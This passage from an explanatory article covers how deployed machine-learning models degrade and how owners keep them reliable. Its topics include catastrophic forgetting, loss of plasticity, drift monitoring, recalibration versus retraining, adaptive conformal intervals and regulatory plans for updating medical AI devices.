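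The theorem gives no guarantee for neural networks, because their loss is usually not bowl-shaped (strongly convex). Perdomo and colleagues proved that without strong convexity, retraining may fail to settle, however weakly people react to the model. Even if retraining settles, the outcome may be bad. If a bank charges some borrowers high interest because it expects them to default, the high payments may cause the defaults that seem to confirm its model.

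If the company never retrained the app, the forecast in the first example would stay at 40 minutes and the trip would keep taking 25. The forecast would be 15 minutes too long once drivers reacted, but the error would not grow after that.

People can also change the data by no longer writing it. Le analysed a case where people can either find out a fact themselves or ask a model. Finding out costs 30% of a right answer's value, and asking is free. At first the model is accurate because it has learned from people who found things out. More people then ask it, so less new text is based on first-hand knowledge, and later models get worse. The decline stops when the model is right 70% of the time, because asking it is then worth as much as finding out. If people can check an answer for 5% of a right answer's value, and look up the truth when it is wrong, accuracy settles at about 93%. Le tested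 this only in simulations.

### Training one network for a long time

Engineers can update a model by continuing to train it instead of training a new one each time. This can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network that learns something new gets much worse at what it had learned before.

A spam filter with two weights can show how training on new data undoes earlier learning. The filter adds up the weights of the words "invoice" and "urgent" when they appear, and the total should be 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. It first trains only on spam that contains both words, and learns a weight of 0.5 for each. It then trains on legitimate emails that contain only "invoice", which lowers that word's weight to 0. The weight of "urgent" stays at 0.5 because the word never appears in these emails. Emails with both words now score 0.5 instead of 1. Weights of 0 for "invoice" and 1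 for "urgent" would handle both kinds of email correctly, and the filter would have learned them if some old spam had been mixed in with the new mail.

Le compared continued training with a fresh start in each round, using OPT-125m and summaries of scientific papers written after that model's original training. In each round, people wrote 30% of the text and the previous model generated the rest. In the later rounds, models given a fresh start assigned the rare words in human text about 38% less probability than models trained only on human text did. For models with continued training, the gap was about 56% and still growing. Le attributes the difference to forgetting, though these models were also learning from their own output.

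In another experiment, continued training helped. Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and generated text that mentioned where they lived. Between rounds, some people moved. The table shows how often the models named the right city in rounds 6 to 10. For the first two columns of results, 30% of the text was up to date and the rest came from the previous model.

| People who move between rounds | Fresh start each round | Continued training | Only up-to-date text |
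|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 65% | 55% |
| 10% | 18% | 50% | 53% |
| 40% | 12% | 28% | 53% |

Models with continued training accumulated knowledge from round to round, and when nobody moved they did better than models trained only on up-to-date text. But when 40% of people moved each round, the models with continued training gave a former city for 21% of people, compared with 8% for models trained from scratch.

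A network can also lose the ability to learn new things, which is called *loss of plasticity*. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained image networks on thousands of small tasks in a row. Each task was to distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, and the tasks did not get harder. The networks got up to 88% of test images right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a simple linear model, and some did worse.

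In a second test, a network was trained to recognise 100 kinds of object, with five added at a time and the old ones kept in the training data. At first it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same images. After 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Forgetting cannot explain this, because the network was still being trained on the old images.

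The most severe failure happened without any change in the task. A simulated ant-shaped robot learned to walk by trial and error on ground with constant friction. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every attempt. This is the closest example in the literature to an algorithm wearing out, but it happened during training, and a copy of the network saved at its best would have kept walking.

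Dohare and colleagues found that many of the networks' units (the small calculators that make up each layer) had become inactive or nearly identical to one another. In the robot's network, the weights had also kept growing. The researchers' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, occasionally resets the least useful units to random starting values. In the test with 100 kinds of object, it reset about one unit in the final 512-unit layer every 200 updates. A reset unit at first has no influence on the network's output, so resetting it disturbs little of what the network has learned. The method then protects the unit from another reset until it has had time to become useful.

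With this method, the image networks kept their ability to learn. The robot, also trained with a slight penalty on large weights, kept improving for 50 million steps. In the test with pairs of objects, the penalty alone let a network keep improving over at least 5,000 tasks. Some popular training techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made loss of plasticity worse. Dohare and colleagues conclude that this loss is not inherent in neural networks.

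Dohare and colleagues did not test large language models because a systematic study would have cost too much. Le's language models showed no obvious loss of plasticity in ten rounds of continued training, but Dohare and colleagues note that the loss may not appear over a small number of tasks.

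## Keeping a model reliable: monitoring, recalibration and retraining

Resetting idle units helps a network that trains continuously, but most models in use are frozen between updates. Their owners keep them reliable by repeatedly measuring how well they work, deciding whether to intervene, repairing them if necessary, and checking that the repaired version is better than the old one.

### Measuring with labels

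If the correct answers arrive promptly, a model's owner can monitor it mostly by counting mistakes. The owner of a spam filter with a 5% error rate could check 1,000 emails a week and investigate any week with 65 or more mistakes, which is just above the normal range. This would cause about one false alarm a year. If the error rate rose to 7%, the count would reach 65 in about 75% of weeks. If it rose only to 5.5%, that would happen in about 9% of weeks. As *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) explains, smaller shifts take more data to detect. Detecting a rise half as large takes about four times as many labelled emails.

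If a model outputs probabilities, its owner should also track calibration. A common measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, the owner groups the predictions into bands, such as 20–30%, and finds the gap in each band between the average predicted probability and the actual frequency. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each band.

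*Time to Retrain?* (2024) argues that detectors of this kind need a label for every case, which is unrealistic for a fast stream of data. But labelling a random sample is often enough. With 400 labelled emails and an error rate of 5%, the standard error of the estimated error rate is about 1.1 percentage points.

### Measuring without labels

Sometimes nobody can label even a sample in time. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the wait for correct answers at 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit. Until then, a lender can only compare recent applications with older ones. One popular measure is the *population stability index*,

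$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the old share of category $i$ and $q_i$ the new share. It is 0 if the shares have not changed, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.2 as drift.

Suppose a model estimates a 10% risk of default for renters and 2% for homeowners. Both estimates were right at launch, when half of the applicants were renters. The table shows two ways the world could change.

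| Renters among applicants | Renters who default | Owners who default | PSI | The model's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as before | 10% → 2% | 2% → 10% | 0 | Wrong for everybody |
| 50% → 90% | 10%, as before | 2%, as before | 0.88 | Still right for everybody |

The first row is pure concept drift, which no comparison of inputs can detect. Monitoring the model's estimates or confidence does not help either, because a frozen model gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The second row would set off an alarm because its value is more than four times the usual threshold, although nothing is wrong with the model.

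Solozobov checked the first case on 1.37 million loans by changing the outcomes and leaving the applications alone. Because the applications were the same, four monitors necessarily showed zero change in every period. Fraudsters can cause this kind of drift on purpose. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes attacks that change the pattern of fraud while the overall mix of transactions looks the same.

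Alarms about harmless drift are also common. Solozobov cites a study by Eck and colleagues of supply-chain models in use, in which every statistical test for drift was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice. In Solozobov's own experiment, natural changes in the loans pushed the combined alarm score to its maximum in the later years, so it could no longer show whether anything had got worse. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) reduced false alarms by watching only the inputs close to a classifier's decision boundary, where a shift is most likely to affect its accuracy. This method still misses drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

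Input monitoring works when inputs and accuracy change together. *Privacy-Preserving Intent Fulfilment and Assurance for 6G RAN* (2026) trained a detection system on one week of data from each of four mobile networks. A week later, one network's data had moved 4.24 units from the original, compared with at most 1.12 for the others, and the system later lost accuracy fastest on that network. Four networks are too few to establish a general threshold. An input alarm is best treated as a reason to collect labels and check accuracy.

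### Deciding whether to intervene

Rahman and Tabassum propose a rule for the loan model described earlier. Every year, it calculates a drift score from the inputs, and the ECE and AUROC from the outcomes. If the drift score is low, the rule does nothing. If the score is moderate, it recalibrates the model only if the ECE is poor. If the score is high, it retrains the model, and also recalibrates it if either the ECE or the AUROC is poor. The idea is that moderate drift often distorts the probabilities without affecting the ranking, while severe drift may damage both.

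The rule has a serious weakness because it is based first on the inputs. If renters and owners swapped their default rates, the drift score would be low and the rule would trigger no action, even though the outcomes showed every estimate was wrong. It would be safer to start with the measured errors and use the drift score only while outcomes are missing.

Frequent retraining may also gain very little. For the fastest-changing mobile network, *Privacy-Preserving Intent Fulfilment and Assurance for 6G RAN* projected that retraining every two weeks instead of weekly would lower recall (the share of relevant cases the system detects) by only 0.012. The projection assumes that each retraining fully restores the original recall.

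### Recalibrating and retraining

Recalibration changes a model's probabilities but not how it ranks cases. The spam filter's 99% estimates were eventually right only 48% of the time, so recalibration would replace 99% with 48%. The filter would not catch more spam, but its owner would know not to delete blocked mail without reading it.

The simplest form of recalibration adjusts a single number, as in the medical formulas, and may need only a few hundred labelled cases. Rahman and Tabassum used *isotonic regression*, a more flexible method that maps old estimates to observed frequencies with a curve that can take any shape as long as it never falls. They compared four policies on loans from 2010 to 2018, assuming that recalibrating costs 1 unit and retraining costs 5.

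| Policy | AUROC | ECE (percentage points) | Yearly fluctuation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 3.5 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 2.6 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year on the latest three years | 0.661 | 2.5 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Intervene selectively, by the rule above | 0.641 | 3.2 | 0.029 | 12 |

Recalibration removed about a quarter of the calibration error and left the ranking almost unchanged, as expected. Yearly retraining improved both. The selective policy retrained once and recalibrated twice, and achieved about three fifths of yearly retraining's gain in AUROC. (At the stated prices these repairs cost 7 units, so the total of 12 probably includes the first training.)

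Rahman and Tabassum stress that the selective policy was also the steadiest. Their measure of fluctuation adds the absolute changes in AUROC and ECE from each year to the next, then averages the totals. Improvements therefore count as fluctuation, and a model that ranked borrowers at random every year could get a perfect score. The evidence that the selective policy is steadier than yearly retraining is also weak. The 95% confidence intervals for fluctuation are 0.026 to 0.069 for the selective policy and 0.028 to 0.066 for yearly retraining, and Rahman and Tabassum chose the rule's thresholds using the same nine years on which they tested it.

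Their results may also overstate how well all the updates work, because the experiment updated each year's model with the outcomes of the previous year's loans. If outcomes take up to three years to arrive, a real lender would have to use older loans.

Retraining more often helped more with the Stack Exchange program that predicts which questions will be popular. Fono and colleagues retrained one copy every 13 weeks on all the questions so far. Its score rose to about 0.80 at each retraining and then fell back, while the copy that was never retrained ended the year doing worse than guessing. Since each improvement faded within the quarter, monthly retraining would probably have worked better, but they did not test it. The peaks may slightly overstate the retrained copy's performance. They exceed the original program's first-week score of 0.76, which could reflect the larger training set or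 some overlap between the training questions and that week's test.

Retraining doesn't always stop a decline. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), retrained fraud detectors had F1 scores 6.4% to 9.5% higher than a detector that was never updated, but the scores of all the detectors fell by 24% to 30% over four test periods. During the steepest part of the decline, fraud also fell from 3.49% to 3.13% of cases. As in the spam example, when fraud is rarer, a larger share of alarms are false, which lowers the F1 score even if a detector is as good as before.

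### Old data, new data and guesses about the future

The best-window calculation gives the theoretical trade-off between having enough data and having recent data. For a practical comparison, Madaan and colleagues used a "latest model", which starts from the previous period's parameters and continues training on each new period's data. They compared it with a model trained on all the data so far, and with several attempts to predict a future model's parameters.

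One attempt averaged the parameters of past models. Another extended their path in a straight line. If $\theta_t$ stands for the current parameters and $\theta_{t-1}$ for the previous ones, the prediction is

$$\tilde{\theta} = \theta_t + \alpha(\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how far to go. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on later data.

| Task | Latest model | All data so far | Average of past models | Straight-line prediction |
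|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of a student in a yearbook photo | 92.6 | 92.1 | 87.3 | 81.8 |
| Topic of a news headline | 70.6 | 69.4 | 68.8 | 66.3 |
| Subject of a scientific paper | 47.3 | 42.8 | 41.1 | 40.7 |
| Land use in a satellite image | 32.3 | 32.8 | 28.6 | 12.5 |

Including all the old data made little difference on three tasks and noticeably hurt performance on the scientific papers. Both ways of predicting parameters did worse than the latest model on every task. A third method, which shrinks all of the latest model's parameters by a few percent, slightly improved predictions of news text but did not help on the tasks in the table.

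To find out why the straight line failed, Madaan and colleagues used future data to find the best value of $\alpha$. It varied erratically from month to month and was sometimes negative, meaning that a step backwards would have been better. Part of the problem is that networks with very different parameters can compute the same function, so the path of the parameters may not show how the data are changing. In an artificial test where the true relation changed smoothly, straight-line and curved predictions worked for a linear model, whose parameters have only one correct value, but not for a neural network.

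### Checking the replacement

An owner should test the old and new models on the same recent cases that neither was trained on. Running the new model on live cases without acting on its output is an even safer test. Solozobov reports that the payment company Adyen runs "ghost" models this way, and that other firms send a small share of their cases to two or three candidates and compare the results. Keeping the old version lets the owner switch back.

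Checking where new training data came from is also worthwhile, because a model trained on the output of earlier models can get worse with each round of retraining.

### Intervals that widen after a miss

None of these repairs guarantees that a model will be accurate next year. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduces a method with a guarantee that holds for any sequence of data, but the guarantee covers only how often the model's stated range contains the right answer.

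Suppose a hospital forecasts its admissions every day and wants a range that contains the true number on 90% of days. The ordinary conformal method uses past errors to set the range, so if 90% of them were at most eight patients, the range is the forecast plus or minus eight. This works if the new day is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that the order of the days makes no difference to their probabilities, but drift makes the order matter.

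The adaptive method therefore changes the percentage after every outcome. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate, $a_t$ the level in use on day $t$ and $g$ the step size. The range on day $t$ is wide enough to cover a share $1-a_t$ of past errors. The next level is

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + g(\alpha - \mathrm{miss}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{miss}_t$ is 1 if the true number fell outside the range and 0 if it did not. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. After a miss at level 0.10, the next range covers 94.5% of past errors instead of 90%. It takes nine hits to undo one miss, so the level can stay in balance only if about one day in ten is a miss.

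The proof is short. If the level falls below 0, the method makes the range unlimited, which cannot miss, so the level starts to rise again. If it goes above 1, the range is empty and must miss. The level therefore always stays between $-g$ and $1+g$. Adding up all the steps shows that the total number of misses differs from its target by exactly $|a_{T+1}-a_1|/g$, so after $T$ steps

$$|\text{average miss rate} - \alpha| \le \frac{\max(a_1,\, 1-a_1) + g}{gT}.$$

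With a starting level of 0.1, a step size of 0.05 and 1,000 days, the right side is 0.019. The hospital's range is certain to miss on 8.1% to 11.9% of those days, even if an adversary chooses the numbers.

Gibbs and Candès used a smaller step size of 0.005, which makes the ranges steadier but the guarantee weaker. The guarantee allows a gap of 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps, and the allowed gap takes about 9,500 steps to fall to 1.9 points. The method did much better than this worst case when they predicted the volatility of 12 share prices. In the examples they plotted, its miss rate over two-year periods strayed from 10% no more than one would expect from chance. A version with a fixed level missed far too often on shares in the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

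Ranges can meet the guarantee without being useful. A forecaster who gave an unlimited range on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth would match the target miss rate exactly but give the hospital no useful information. If the underlying forecasts get worse, the adaptive method keeps its miss rate near the target by widening the ranges.

It also gives no guarantee for any particular day. With the step size of 0.005 and a level that starts at 0.1, the forecast can miss 23 times in a row before the range becomes unlimited. Those misses could come during an epidemic, when the hospital needs the forecast most. With a step size of 0.05, the range becomes unlimited after three misses in a row, but it then stays unlimited for the next seven days.

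### Late labels and hidden errors

The adaptive method also needs prompt feedback on whether each range contained the actual outcome. Delayed feedback also makes retraining data older. If labels take 180 days to arrive and a company retrains every quarter, its newest training data are already six months old when the model goes into use, and nine months old by the next update.

Labels can also mislead when people act on the predictions. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of kidney injury, and treatment halves the risk. If doctors treat all of them, 20 become ill, and the model appears to have predicted twice the true risk. If an engineer then recalibrates the model to predict 20%, doctors may decide not to treat similar patients, and 40 out of every 100 would become ill. To avoid this, the hospital has to record who received treatment and estimate what would have happened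 without it, which is much harder than comparing predictions with outcomes.

Lenders have a related problem in that they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. Rahman and Tabassum's data, for instance, contain only granted loans. If a model wrongly rejects a whole group of good borrowers, the lender has no repayment records from that group to reveal the mistake.

### Permission to update a medical model

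The maker of a medical device cannot always release a better model as soon as it is ready. In the United States, significant changes to an authorised device generally require a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. The maker can avoid repeated submissions with a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP). The plan describes future updates, and the FDA reviews it together with the device.

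The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. In such a plan, the developer of a kidney injury model might commit to retraining it every quarter on the latest two years of records, and to releasing the new version only if it ranks patients at least as well as the old one and is at least as well calibrated. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes still require a new submission.

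Other regulators are taking a similar approach. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) has completed *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), which advises regulators on adopting such plans. According to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, the document covers medical software in general and assumes that the device's intended use stays the same. A plan could therefore cover routine retraining of the kidney model, but not turning it into a sepsis model.

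The rules for devices based on generative AI are less settled. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked how to monitor such devices after they go on sale, among other questions. It had received more than 500 comments when RAPS published *GenAI*, a report on the responses.

### What an update costs

The prices in the loan study are assumptions, and a real organisation would have to estimate its own. Suppose a retraining costs $K$, including tests and paperwork, and the monthly loss from using an ageing model starts at zero and grows by $c$ every month. Retraining every $\tau$ months then costs on average

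$$\frac{K}{\tau} + \frac{c\tau}{2}$$

per month, which is lowest at $\tau = \sqrt{2K/c}$. If $K$ is \$20,000 and $c$ is \$1,000, the best interval is about 6.3 months. If retraining cost four times as much, the best interval would double.

This schedule suits steady drift, but if a hospital replaces its record-keeping software overnight and the model can no longer read heart rates, waiting for the next scheduled update would be a mistake.
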